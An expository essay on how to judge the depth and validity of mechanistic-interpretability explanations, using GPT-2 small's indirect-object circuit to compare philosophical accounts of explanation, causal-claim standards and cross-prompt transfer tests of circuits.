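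Some argue that Hitchcock and Woodward measure depth only by how many questions an explanation answers about what would have happened if things had been different. On this account, Newton's laws are deeper than Galileo's because they make the Earth's mass explicit, so they can also be used to work out what would happen if that mass were different. But the account can't rank two explanations of a woman's pulmonary embolism when her pregnancy caused a thrombosis that led to the embolism. "Thrombosis causes embolisms" is broader than "pregnancy causes embolisms", because smoking and birth control pills can also cause thrombosis. However, the broader claim only answers questions about what would have happened without the thrombosis, while the narrower one answers questions about what would have happened without the pregnancy. Neither answers more questions, so Hitchcock and Woodward have no reason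 to call either one deeper.

B is broader than A, but A gives more guidance about the network. Blanchard and colleagues make a similar point about neurons, which signal to each other by releasing neurotransmitters through a channel that opens at certain voltages. We can infer from this mechanism that the signal will fail if the channel malfunctions or if a drug already occupies the receiving neuron's receptors. Likewise, A identifies the heads that carry out the algorithm on one template, so we know which changes to the network could stop the algorithm from working on that template.

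A would be even more guiding if we specified which template it holds for. On Blanchard and colleagues' account of depth, this explicit restriction is an improvement, whereas on Hitchcock and Woodward's it adds no depth. Both views seem reasonable, since we still wouldn't learn what the model does on other templates, but we would know not to rely on A there.

### Precision against insensitivity

The philosophers Petri Ylikoski and Jaakko Kuorikoski proposed in 2010 that explanatory power has five dimensions: insensitivity to background conditions, precision, factual accuracy, integration with other knowledge, and cognitive salience, which is roughly how easily people can grasp the explanation and reason with it. They describe an insensitive explanation as one for which "the same answer would be correct for a larger group of what-if questions". Blanchard and colleagues equate this insensitivity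 with breadth. Ylikoski and Kuorikoski ask how much the background can change before a single answer becomes wrong, whereas Hitchcock and Woodward ask whether a generalization gives the right answers, which may differ, as its own variables change.

Some of these dimensions trade off against each other. *Finely tuned models sacrifice explanatory depth* (Azhar and Loeb, 2020) cites Ylikoski and Kuorikoski's point that a more precise explanation tends to be more sensitive, because a smaller disturbance can make it false. Suppose that replacing "store" with "park" in the prompt lowers the logit difference from 3.5 to 3.2. A's prediction would then be wrong, but B's prediction that "Mary" will outrank "John" would still be right.

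B therefore does better on insensitivity, and probably on salience, since three steps are easier to follow than 26 heads. A does better on precision. It may also do better on integration, because it includes induction heads, and *Evaluating Explanations* cites evidence that models reuse these heads for many other tasks. Which account has more explanatory power overall depends on how much weight each dimension gets.

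### Removing what makes no difference

In the 2008 book *Depth*, Michael Strevens starts with a description of an event's physical causes that is complete enough to entail that the event occurred. Strevens then removes each detail, or replaces it with something weaker, as long as the description still entails the event. The factors that remain are the ones that made a difference to whether the event occurred. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* illustrates this with a broken window. Many details of the impact affect exactly how the window shatters but not whether it shatters, so the procedure removes them.

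Without a further limit, this procedure would end in explanations like "either a rock or a sonic boom hit the window". Strevens therefore requires an explanation to be cohesive, meaning that the physical processes that would make it true must closely resemble one another. This rules out the window example, because rock impacts and sonic booms are too different.

For a neural network, the starting point would be the full record of weights and activations on a prompt. If the event to explain is that "Mary" outranked "John", the explanation omits the exact activations and any heads whose removal would leave the ranking unchanged. The result would look like A with less detail. For example, it might include the fact that the Name Movers together raised the logit for "Mary" by more than some minimum amount.

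B removes much more. If the model uses different heads on different templates, B may fail the cohesion requirement, as the explanation that mentions rocks and sonic booms does. If the model always uses the same heads, B treats them as a black box. Strevens allows this but holds that opening the box would make the explanation deeper. A does better in both cases, even though it also treats the MLP blocks as a black box and probably contains details that Strevens would remove.

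Strevens also has an attractive account of idealization. He argues that a false assumption does no harm if it concerns something that makes no difference, and that it can be informative because it shows what doesn't matter. Running a circuit with every head outside it fixed at its average output is an idealization of this kind, and is harmless to the extent that variation in those heads doesn't affect the answer.

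The main difficulty is applying the measure. Strevens looks for the best combination of generality, cohesion and accuracy, but a review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that he doesn't fully explain how to measure the three or weigh them against each other. The philosopher Angela Potochnik also objects that ecologists use the same equations for many kinds of predator and prey, from lions and zebras to spiders and flies, and seem untroubled that the underlying physical processes have little in common. By Strevens's standard, these explanations are not very deep on their own.

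### Abstraction

*Explanatory Depth* (Weslake, 2010) argues that explanations outside fundamental physics can be deeper than explanations within it. The argument depends on the range of possible systems an explanation applies to, including physically impossible ones. If gases obeyed the laws of thermodynamics in two different worlds, but their molecules followed Newton's laws in one and quite different laws in the other, thermodynamics would apply in both worlds and each theory of molecules in only one. On Weslake's view, thermodynamics therefore gives the deeper explanation. Strevens would presumably draw the opposite conclusion, since such different molecular processes would not be cohesive.

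By this measure B is much deeper than A, because B applies to any system that runs the algorithm, whether a transformer with entirely different heads or a person with a pencil. Hitchcock and Woodward would reply that this only gives B wider scope, and that we learn nothing more about GPT-2 from knowing that a person could run the same algorithm.

But abstraction can also add depth by Hitchcock and Woodward's own standard. Clarke, in *The Explanatory Virtue of Abstracting Away from Idiosyncratic and Messy Detail*, gives the example of Eve, who hallucinates after taking 2,500 mg of mescaline. "She took over 1,000 mg" is less specific about the dose than "she took 2,500 mg", but Clarke argues that it conveys that any dose above 1,000 mg would have made Eve hallucinate and any dose below it would not. It therefore answers more what-if questions about Eve herself. In contrast, "she took over 1,000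 mg and is a lawyer" is true but gives an incorrect explanation, because it suggests that her profession mattered.

A list of heads can mislead in the same way. If only 20 of the 26 heads affect the answer on some template, a list of all 26 wrongly suggests that the other six matter there. A avoids this because it includes a prediction for each ablation. B's abstractness makes it deeper in Hitchcock and Woodward's sense only to the extent that it lets us predict what GPT-2 would do with other prompts.

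### Outcomes that barely change

Physicists tend to distrust a model that gives the observed result only if its parameters have very precise values. Azhar and Loeb argue that this kind of fine-tuning makes an explanation shallower, and they propose a formula for how much. For each parameter $i$, let $\Delta_i$ be the width of the range of values it could have, and let $v_i$ be the width of the range around its actual value in which the outcome does not change significantly. Then the fine-tuning $G_i$ and the depth $D$ are

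$$G_i = \log_{10}\frac{\Delta_i}{v_i}, \qquad D = \frac{1}{(1+G_1)(1+G_2)\cdots(1+G_n)}$$

Depth is 1 if no parameter could change the outcome, and it approaches 0 as the fine-tuning increases.

Their main example is the flatness of space. Space is flat if a density parameter, $\Omega$, equals 1, and its observed present value is within about 0.003 of 1. In the big-bang model of the early 1970s, any deviation from 1 grows over time, so for space to be as flat as it is today, $\Omega$ must have been within roughly $10^{-52}$ of 1 when the universe was $10^{-34}$ seconds old. If $\Omega$ could have started anywhere between 0 and 10, this explanation has a depth of about 0.02. The theory of cosmic inflation adds an earlier burst of accelerated expansion that drives $\Omega$ towards 1. If the burst lasts long enough, almost any starting value leads to a flat universe, and the depth rises to about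 0.98 or more.

Azhar and Loeb acknowledge that they look for an outcome that stays the same, whereas Hitchcock and Woodward look for a generalization that stays true as the outcome changes. For example, the Backup Name Movers make the answer change less when someone ablates the Name Movers, which makes the explanation of the answer deeper by Azhar and Loeb's formula. For Hitchcock and Woodward, an ablation that leaves the answer unchanged would not count as a testing intervention.

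To apply the formula to A, suppose that researchers can multiply each head's output by any number from 0 to 2, where 1 is the actual value, and that the logit difference stays about the same over half of that range. Then each $G_i$ is about 0.3, and the depth is $1/1.3^{26}$, or about 0.001. An account with only one such parameter would score 0.77. B has no numerical parameters, so the formula doesn't give it a score, but any reasonable extension of the formula would probably rank it above A.

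This isn't strong evidence that B is deeper. A's score is low mainly because it has 26 parameters, and it would be higher if researchers had grouped the heads into seven classes with one parameter each. The score also depends on how precisely people measure the outcome. In another example, Azhar and Loeb draw random samples from a known probability distribution and use a model of the correct form to explain the samples' average properties. In one run, the depth was 0.578 with 100 samples and 0.222 with ten million, because more data narrowed the range of acceptable outcomes. They suggest using the measure mainly to compare explanations of the same observation.

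### Objections to depth as invariance

Some objections apply to any measure of depth based on what-if questions. *Invariance and Explanatory Depth* rejects counting interventions, comparing them by importance, as Woodward does, and comparing them by variety. In its example about why water in a freezer is frozen, one generalization holds under interventions that are at least as important and more varied, but another seems to explain better because it cites a cause proportional to the effect, meaning one with the right amount of detail.

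Blanchard and colleagues give a similar numerical example, with two explanations of why some water froze. One combines the exact temperature, −17.3 °C, with a rule that gives the state of water at every temperature. The other is only that the temperature was below 0 °C. The rule covers every what-if question about temperature, but the exact figure is irrelevant to whether the water froze.

Woodward now accepts proportionality as a virtue of causal explanations. This is a natural reply, but it would require Hitchcock and Woodward to give up the idea that an explanation's goodness depends only on its range of invariance, because, according to *Invariance and Explanatory Depth*, they treated "depth", "quality" and "goodness" as synonyms. Proportionality also makes the ranking of A and B depend on the question. B has about the right amount of detail to explain why "Mary" outranked "John", while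 A has about the right amount to explain why the logit difference was 3.5 and not 3.2.

A different objection is that the most detailed explanation always counts as the deepest. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, and Weslake both argue that lower-level explanations will always answer more what-if questions than higher-level ones. In a neural network, the deepest explanation would then be the complete list of weights. Franklin-Hall adds that Woodward's further criteria either fail to correct this or overcorrect, favoring explanations so abstract that they explain almost nothing. For circuits, an example might be an account C on which GPT-2 outputs a word that fits the sentence. C is probably more stable than B, but it explains very little.

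Some philosophers accept that more detail is better. Elliott Sober argues that one can always add lower-level details to an explanation, and that at worst they explain too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that each carcinogen in cigarette smoke accounts for only some cases of lung cancer, whereas smoking makes a difference to nearly all of them. Similarly, if GPT-2 used different heads for different templates, each list of heads would explain its behaviour on only some templates.

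Woodward replied in 2021 that coarse variables can make finer details irrelevant. Once we know the temperature and pressure of a gas, how its molecules are moving makes almost no further difference to its large-scale behaviour. The position and name signals in GPT-2 might work the same way. Researchers could check this by finding different activations that carry the same two signals and seeing whether the model gives the same answer. The reply is convincing where such a check succeeds, but it does not show that networks in general have useful coarse variables.

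### Explanatory virtues for interpretability

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi offer criteria designed specifically for interpretability. They begin with a case in which two teams analysed the same model and task and produced contradictory explanations that both appeared valid.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi first require an explanation to be valid, which means that it concerns the network itself, refers to real entities inside it, traces a causal chain step by step, and makes testable predictions. They then compare valid explanations by twelve virtues, which they draw from four philosophical traditions. Let $x_T$ be the data that researchers used to build an explanation $E$, with individual data points $x_{T,i}$. Let $x_I$ be data that they did not have at the time, and $k(E)$ a measure of the explanation's complexity. Four of the definitions are:

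| Virtue | Definition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | $P(x_T \mid E)$ | fits the original data |
| Fruitfulness | $P(x_I \mid E)$ | fits new data |
| Co-explanation | $\log \frac{P(x_T \mid E)}{\prod_i P(x_{T,i} \mid E)}$ | accounts for the data together better than one at a time |
| Being hard to vary | $E$ is a local maximum of $\log P(x_T \mid E) - k(E)$ | no small change improves the balance of accuracy and simplicity |

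They think the most important virtues for choosing between explanations are simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary. They rate circuit research as strong on accuracy, moderate on simplicity, and weak on fruitfulness and on unifying different phenomena.

Invariance is not one of Ayonrinde and Jaburi's twelve virtues. Hitchcock and Woodward's minimum condition roughly corresponds to the requirements that an explanation be causal and testable. Beyond that minimum, fruitfulness is the virtue closest to invariance. If the new data used to judge fruitfulness are the results of interventions, a fruitful explanation is one that continues to hold under those interventions. But the definition also allows the new data to be ordinary prompts, and a rule based on a mere correlation could score just as well on those. Ayonrinde and Jaburi choose virtues that they think indicate that an explanation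 is true, while Hitchcock and Woodward want to know how much an explanation explains, given that its generalization is true over some range.

B is excluded from the comparison because it doesn't refer to anything inside the network. A is valid, but it may not be hard to vary. Wang and colleagues found that leaving out the ten Backup and Negative Name Movers brought the circuit's performance closer to the full model's. If the data consist only of that performance, a list of the remaining 16 heads is simpler and more accurate than A's list of 26. The longer list may do better if the data also include the completeness test results. Whether A is hard to vary therefore depends on which interventions count as data.

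Ayonrinde and Jaburi find Compact Proofs the most promising method. It turns an explanation into a mathematical proof of a lower bound on the model's accuracy over some distribution of inputs. A better explanation gives a shorter proof or a higher bound. The bound applies to the unmodified model, so it doesn't by itself cover what would happen if someone changed an attention head. Researchers don't yet know how to get useful bounds for much larger models.

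### Choosing a measure

Saatsi (2022), in *Explanatory Power*, distinguishes a factual dimension of explanatory power, which is how an explanation relates to reality, from a pragmatic one, which is how it relates to the people using it. Whether A's predictions are correct on its template is a matter of fact, but how much precision someone should give up to cover 49 more templates depends on what they want to do.

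Blanchard and colleagues imagine a drug that reliably cures patients with one variant of a gene, but unpredictably cures some patients with another variant and harms others. The claim "The drug causes recovery" covers more of the people the drug cures, but "The drug causes recovery in patients with the first variant" is safer for a doctor to act on. The choice between the two claims depends on whether it matters more to help as many patients as possible or to avoid harming any.

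The same reasoning applies to circuits:

| Purpose | Most relevant measure | Better account |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the model's answers on new sentence templates | breadth | B |
| Change the answer by editing the network | range of invariance under changes to heads | A |
| Find out which damage to the network could stop the algorithm | guidance | A |
| Compare different systems that run the same algorithm | Weslake's abstraction | B |
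| Find out whether the answer depends on exact activation values | Azhar and Loeb's fine-tuning | neither, without further tests |

It is best to settle the purpose before comparing accounts, since otherwise one can easily pick whichever measure favors the account one already likes. Some purposes also need more than either account provides. Suppose a company wants to remove some heads from GPT-2 to make it cheaper to run, and then use it on legal contracts. Account A covers the model with heads missing on one template, and Account B covers the intact model on 50 templates, so neither predicts what the reduced model will do with a contract.

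## Stating a circuit claim and its domain of validity

"GPT-2 small uses this circuit to identify indirect objects" is a fair summary of what Wang and colleagues found, but it is hard to falsify because it doesn't specify which sentences count, how closely the circuit has to match the full model, or whether the claim is about these 26 heads or the algorithm they carry out. Loose claims are also hard to compare. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their methods were too inconsistent for a comparison.

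### What a claim has to fix

A claim's domain of validity is the set of models, inputs and interventions for which someone asserts it, plus a tolerance for error. A testable claim also needs an outcome measure and a level of description.

| Item | In Wang and colleagues' study |
|---|---|
| Model and checkpoint | GPT-2 small, with the weights OpenAI released |
| Inputs | prompts from 15 templates and 100 first names |
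| Interventions | mean ablation of the heads outside the circuit, with the MLP blocks intact |
| Outcome measure | average logit difference between the indirect object and the subject |
| Tolerance | implicit; the measured gap was 13% |
| Level of description | both 26 named heads and a three-step algorithm |

Results can depend on any of these items. *FlyHack* (2026) tested claims about a model of the fly's visual system whose connections follow the animal's real wiring. Even with the wiring fixed, the circuits differed between trained copies of the model and depended on how the researcher represented a circuit. Effect sizes depended on the intervention.

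A result with a 13% gap counts as a success if the tolerance is 20% but not if it is 10%, so researchers should choose the tolerance before they see the gap.

A circuit claim's level of description is easy to overlook. *Interpretive Validity*, a page on the Mechanistic Validity website, gives three readings of "head 9.9 is a name mover". It could mean that the head's activations affect the answer, that the head carries out the copying step of an algorithm, or that the head's function is to identify and copy indirect objects. Ablation supports only the first reading. The second requires interchange interventions that compare the network with an explicit algorithm, and the third requires tests of behaviour on many kinds of prompts.

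Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recommend treating the level of description itself as a hypothesis. They cite evidence that some algorithms stayed fairly consistent during training and across model sizes while the components carrying them out changed. A claim that specific heads perform a task may therefore be false at a later checkpoint, even if the model still uses the same algorithm.

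### Estimands and equivalence classes

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, borrow three terms from causal inference to make claims like these more precise. The estimand is the quantity that would answer the question if someone could compute it exactly. For the faithfulness test, the estimand is the average logit difference over every prompt the templates can produce, with the heads outside the circuit ablated. A sample of prompts gives only an estimate. The intervention class is the set of manipulations researchers need to estimate the estimand.

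The equivalence class is the set of hypotheses that the interactions so far cannot tell apart. Joshi and colleagues illustrate it with two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. Looking at them, weighing them or picking them up reveals no difference, but a magnet does. If two sets of heads give the same results under mean ablation, they belong to one equivalence class until someone finds an intervention that separates them. Until then, the evidence supports calling either set "a circuit", but not "the circuit", which implies that it is unique.

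### The causal ladder

Joshi and colleagues classify claims using Judea Pearl's causal ladder, whose rungs are association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one rung does not by itself support a claim on a higher one. Their main example is a language model's refusal of harmful requests, which prompts called jailbreaks can overcome.

| Rung | Question | What an answer supports | What it does not support |
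|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations correlate with refusal? | One can predict refusal from this layer. | The model represents or computes refusal there. |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions. | This is the only refusal mechanism, or it will work on new jailbreaks. |
| Counterfactual | On this jailbreak, which change in activations would have caused refusal? | This change would have caused refusal on this run. | The same change would work on other prompts. |

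Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without further assumptions, which seems too pessimistic for claims about a network's own activations. Pearl's method for answering a counterfactual question starts by inferring the hidden factors behind what actually happened, but a network has none once the researcher fixes the weights, the prompt and any random numbers used to choose the output. The researcher can therefore answer the question with one more run, as with other what-if questions about a single prompt.

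Their warning applies better to counterfactuals about concepts. For example, to find out whether the model would have refused if it had recognized the request as harmful, we first have to establish which change in activations counts as recognizing harm.

Researchers often word their claims more strongly than their methods justify. Joshi and colleagues had the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 compare the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them. For 53.5% of the claims, a reader could take the wording to imply a higher rung than the method reached. A typical case was a patching result described as "the circuit". The figure fell to 47% when they excused claims whose only overstatement was the word "the" or a conventional verb. When seven AI models regraded the claims independently, their figures ranged from 34% to 66%.

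The problem therefore looks common, but "about half" is only a rough estimate, and the grading depends on contested words. The graders' instructions put "encodes" on the counterfactual rung, while Joshi and colleagues' checklist for other researchers puts it on the associational rung. It is safer to avoid such verbs or to state which experimental result they stand for. Joshi and colleagues stress that they measured how readers could interpret the wording, not whether the findings were wrong.

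### Identification assumptions

Even an experiment on the right rung supports a causal claim only under certain conditions, called identification assumptions. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, a separate paper with the same short title, list three for activation patching:

- The targeted components account for all the causal pathways.
- Patching does not activate a parallel pathway that is normally dormant.
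- The outcome measure captures the behaviour in question.

A high faithfulness score does not show that these assumptions hold. Lin and Liu call it "validation metric substitution" when a paper uses such a score as causal support without stating the assumptions.

Lin and Liu audited 10 papers. One coder recorded what kind of causal claim each abstract made, whether the main text stated identification assumptions, whether the paper tested them, and whether it substituted a validation metric for them. No paper had a section devoted to the assumptions, although six discussed them in part. None included what they counted as a falsifiability test, and three had a partial sensitivity analysis. Five papers substituted a validation metric for the assumptions, and three more did so partly. Wang and colleagues' *Interpretability in the Wild* discussed the assumptions in part and fully substituted a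 metric for them.

In a second audit, two people coded 30 papers. Lin and Liu counted 19 or 26 of these as substituting a validation metric, depending on how they resolved disagreements between the coders. The coders agreed on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions in only 57% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.26. Lin and Liu attribute the low agreement to unclear papers, but unclear coding rules could equally explain it.

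Lin and Liu also report that none of the 30 papers had a dedicated section. But they acknowledge that the coders read only titles, abstracts and basic metadata, and such a section would normally appear in the main text. The 10-paper audit is therefore better evidence, but Lin and Liu also acknowledge that they chose those papers deliberately, so the audits do not show how common the problem is in the field.

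Their proposed disclosure norm does not depend on the exact counts. It has five parts:

1. State in the abstract whether the claim is causal.
2. If it is, name the strategy that supports it.
3. List the assumptions, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, test it, show how the conclusions would change without it, or state what finding would count against it.
5. Discuss how the conclusions change if key assumptions fail.

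The fourth part is probably the most useful because it is the hardest to satisfy with boilerplate. For the indirect-object circuit, Lin and Liu would ask Wang and colleagues to test whether the 26 heads cover all the pathways and whether patching activates other pathways.

### The Mechanistic Validity framework

Mechanistic Validity, a website with pages dated May 2026 and no named author, offers a more detailed framework for judging claims that a component implements a computation. It divides the evidence into five types of validity:

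| Type | Main question |
|---|---|
| Construct | Does the name, such as "name mover", pick out something well defined? |
| Internal | Do the components cause the behaviour, and are they specific to it? |
| External | Do interventions have the expected effects, and in other settings too? |
| Measurement | Are the measurements reliable and calibrated? |
| Interpretive | Does the evidence justify the explanation? |

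Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts* defines five tiers for circuit claims: proposed, causally suggestive, mechanistically supported, triangulated, and validated within a stated scope. It has separate verdicts for claims that the evidence contradicts and for claims that the evidence cannot distinguish from their rivals. The framework gives no overall score, because two circuits with the same faithfulness may be supported by very different evidence.

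Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* rates the indirect-object circuit as causally suggestive, approaching mechanistically supported. It credits Wang and colleagues with strong evidence that its attention heads are necessary and sufficient under mean ablation, and a coherent explanation of the circuit's steps. The main gap is specificity. If ablating the same heads also damaged, say, subject-verb agreement, they might be a general bottleneck for processing syntax. The page lays out a test of three circuits on four tasks to check for this, but only one of the twelve combinations has a result. It also notes that the 87% faithfulness figure has no confidence interval.

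These criticisms are useful, but the verdict is unreliable. Under the site's rules, a claim stays at "proposed" unless researchers stated in advance what would disconfirm it. The case study acknowledges that Wang and colleagues did not do this, yet puts their claim a tier higher. It uses 87% for both the performance the circuit recovers alone and the drop from ablating it, which are different quantities. It also describes the evidence as purely lesion-style, although Wang and colleagues also inverted the position signal and shifted the answer to "John".

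Other pages conflict too. *Verdicts* lists a small network trained on modular addition as validated, while Mechanistic Validity's *The Five Validity Types* states that no published paper has reached that tier. The framework is more useful as a list of questions than as a grading system.

### Can narrow conditions save any claim?

One objection to stating a domain of validity is that it lets a circuit's defenders narrow the claim after every failure. If the circuit fails on long sentences, they can reply that the claim was only about short ones, and continue this way until it covers only the prompts that worked. Mechanistic Validity gives similar examples, such as explaining away low faithfulness by calling the circuit "distributed".

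Adding restrictions can save almost any claim, but each one leaves the claim with less content. The broader claim is still refuted, and the narrower one is a new claim that needs new tests. The old data provide little support for it, because its defenders chose the restriction to fit those data.

A condition that researchers state in advance and have a reason for is different from one they add after seeing failures. The three-step algorithm discards any name that occurs twice, so it cannot pick out a single name if no name is repeated. Researchers can therefore exclude sentences without a repeated name before testing any of them. They can also predict that in one such sentence, "Mary and John went to the store, and Peter gave a drink to", the algorithm will give no reason to prefer "Mary" to "John". If the circuit instead fails on a set of sentences longer than 20 tokens, and researchers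 then restrict the claim to sentences of up to 20 tokens, the restriction only describes those failures, because nothing in the account explains the limit.

When a condition was written down does not settle on its own whether it is justified. A researcher who has already seen the circuit fail on long sentences can still write the condition down before the official test, and a condition added after a failure can turn out to be justified. Suppose a researcher proposes that the circuit failed because the position signal fades with distance. Strengthening the signal in new long sentences should then restore the correct answer, and weakening it in short ones should cause the same errors. If both predictions succeed, distance has become part of the explanation, much as the Earth's mass became part of the explanation of falling bodies when Newton's laws replaced Galileo's.

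Mechanistic Validity asks researchers to fix the metric, threshold and dataset in advance, partly to stop them from switching to a more favorable metric later. Bugaud's *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* proposes registering the criterion before anyone generates the test data, then testing the prediction blind on held-out models.

A restriction such as "short sentences only" may mean that nobody has tested longer sentences, or that the mechanism fails on them. Mechanistic Validity's *How to Audit a Claim* requires researchers to name the conditions they have not tested. The framework's highest tier also requires them to test cases just outside the stated scope and show that the mechanism fails there.

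### One claim at three strengths

The sentence about GPT-2 small could stand for any of the three claims below. The tolerances are illustrative.

The weak claim is that, in the released GPT-2 small, the 26 heads are enough to roughly reproduce the average result. On new prompts from the 15 templates, mean-ablating the other 118 heads while leaving the MLP blocks intact changes the average logit difference by at most 20%. One observation would refute it:

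- The average changes by more than 20% on a sample of new prompts large enough to rule out chance.

Neither finding another circuit that works equally well nor a failure under zero ablation would refute the weak claim. The claim is easy to test but explains little, since it predicts only that the output will stay about the same.

The medium claim concerns what the four S-Inhibition heads transmit. For the same model and templates, setting their position and name signals gives an average logit difference within 0.3 of

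$$Y = 0.28 + 2.31\,S_{pos} + 0.99\,S_{tok}$$

This is Wang and colleagues' equation with the missing constant added. The claim covers their six combinations and equal blends of any two of them. For example, averaging the heads' outputs from the original run and a run with only the position signal inverted should give $S_{pos} = 0$ and $S_{tok} = 1$, so the equation predicts 1.27. That combination is not one of the six used to fit the coefficients, so it is a real test. Any of these observations would refute the medium claim:

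- The blend gives an average below 0.97 or above 1.57.
- One of the six original combinations misses its prediction by more than 0.3 on new prompts.
- Patching in outputs that carry the same two signals but come from a different template changes the average by more than 0.3.

The strong claim is that GPT-2 small uses the three-step algorithm on every common type of English sentence that names two people, repeats one name and calls for the other. It adds that these 26 heads carry out the algorithm with at least 95% accuracy on each type, and that no smaller set of heads matches the full model's average logit difference as closely. Any of these observations would refute it:

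- On one common type of sentence, the full model usually gives the right name but the circuit alone does not.
- Interchange interventions on the position signal shift the answer to a name that the algorithm does not predict.
- A smaller set of heads matches the full model at least as closely.

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) explains why the last part of the strong claim is hard to establish. One example can show that a circuit of a given size suffices, but showing that no smaller circuit does requires ruling out every smaller one. With 144 heads to choose from, there are more than $10^{27}$ sets of 25 or fewer. A single smaller circuit that suffices would refute this part of the claim, and Wang and colleagues had already found one. Their 13-head circuit, which has no Backup or Negative Name Movers, came closer to the full model's logit difference than the 26-head circuit did.

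## Testing a circuit on other inputs

To test whether the account of the indirect-object circuit holds beyond Wang and colleagues' 15 templates, researchers have to change the prompts but keep the task the same. They can start by running the original circuit on one new set of prompts, but a failure would be hard to interpret. The circuit may lack parts that the model needs for the new prompts, the model may solve them in a different way, or the scoring may be misleading. It is easier to tell which with a cross-condition transfer test, where researchers find a separate circuit for each kind of prompt and then run every circuit on every kind.

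### How the test works

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) ran this test on four tasks in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They first wrote variants of each task that changed one feature at a time. For the sentence about Mary, John and the store, they put John's name first, added a sentence about Mary in the middle, added a third person, or replaced the names with "Person X" and "Person Y".

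It can be hard to keep the task the same across variants. One variant ends with "John was given drink by", where the right answer is still "Mary", but Mary is now the giver, so the model has to find the other name rather than the recipient. Researchers also need to check that the model can do each variant. GPT-2 small was right on 99.8% of the prompts with letters but only 60.8% of those with three people.

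The next step is to run the same discovery method on each variant separately. Rai and colleagues mainly used EAP-IG, which uses gradients to estimate how much the output would change if an edge carried its value from a corrupted prompt. They kept the 5% of edges with the largest estimated effects. According to Makou and colleagues, Méloux and others showed in 2025 that such gradient-based scores vary widely between inputs.

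Jaccard overlap measures how similar two circuits are by dividing the number of edges they share by the number that appear in either. When Rai and colleagues split one variant's prompts in half and found a circuit on each half, the two circuits had an overlap of only 0.58, compared with 0.026 for two random sets of edges of that size. It is therefore best to find several circuits for each variant, to avoid mistaking noise for a difference between variants.

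Every circuit then runs on held-out prompts from every variant. Let $m(C)$ be the average logit difference with only the circuit intact, $m(G)$ that of the full model, and $m(\varnothing)$ that of the model with the whole circuit ablated too. Rai and colleagues define faithfulness as

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model, and a score of 0 means it does no better than the model with everything ablated. Scores can fall below 0 or above 1.

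The scores form a table with a row for each circuit and a column for each prompt variant. The useful comparison is between scores in the same column, because the model's behavior is harder to reproduce on some variants than on others. If the circuit found on variant $i$ scores $f_{ij}$ on variant $j$, its shortfall on variant $j$ is $f_{jj} - f_{ij}$.

Some shortfalls are due to chance. To allow for this, Rai and colleagues scored each variant's own circuit on two random resamples of its 200 test prompts and recorded the difference between the two scores. They did this 2,000 times and took the 95th percentile of the differences as the variant's noise floor. They counted a transfer as a failure only if the shortfall exceeded the larger of the two variants' noise floors.

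### Two transfer tables

Circuits can differ in their edges without any clear difference in what they compute. Rai and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to add numbers using three phrasings: "the addition of", "the sum of" and "how much is". The scores were:

| Circuit from | Addition of | Sum of | How much is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition of | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.01 |
| Sum of | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
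| How much is | 0.96 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

These circuits overlap by only 0.51 to 0.56, so each lacks about 30% of the edges in any other. Yet within each column, no circuit scores more than 0.03 below the one found on that column's phrasing. The overlap is about what one would expect from noise, so the differences in edges alone don't show that the model adds differently depending on the phrasing.

The scores are very different when the model computes different things. An entity binding prompt lists which object is in which box, followed by a question about what one of the boxes contains. The table below compares circuits for entity binding and addition in the same model, along with a circuit from an equal mix of both kinds of prompts.

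| Circuit from | Addition | Entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The addition circuit falls short by 0.77 on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit falls short by 0.80 on addition. The table shows what a clear failure looks like, though variants of one task will rarely differ this much.

The mixture circuit does well on both tasks, but 15% of its edges appear only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the entity-binding circuit. Someone who saw only its scores might mistake it for a single mechanism, so it is important to find a circuit on each variant separately.

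### Early tests of the indirect-object circuit

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the circuit on prompts where the three-step algorithm should fail. They inserted "Mary was happy" before "John gave a drink to", so that both names occur twice and the algorithm discards them both. A longer version mentioned Mary a third time. They measured the average logit difference on 200 prompts of each kind:

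| Prompts | Full model | Circuit | Circuit ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Mary twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Mary three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The model still preferred "Mary", but less strongly with each repetition, while the circuit's preference stayed strong. A circuit with a ratio of 2.59 is as unfaithful as one with a ratio far below 1.

Nainani and colleagues traced the discrepancy to how they ran the circuit. In Wang and colleagues' circuit, only the second "John" has a path through the Duplicate Token and Induction heads to the end of the prompt, and mean ablation removes the corresponding signal from the repeated "Mary". The ablation therefore determines which name the S-Inhibition heads suppress, and that name is always the wrong answer. In the full model, S-Inhibition head 8.6 attended about equally to both repeated names, but in the circuit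 it attended more than twice as much to "John".

They then looked for circuits for the new prompts and found the same 26 heads. The original circuit had 110 edges, and the new ones needed 10 more when Mary occurs twice and 20 more when she occurs three times. With these edges, the ratios became 0.77 and 0.79. They built the new circuits by adding to the old one, which partly explains the complete overlap, but they also found no important new heads when they searched with path patching.

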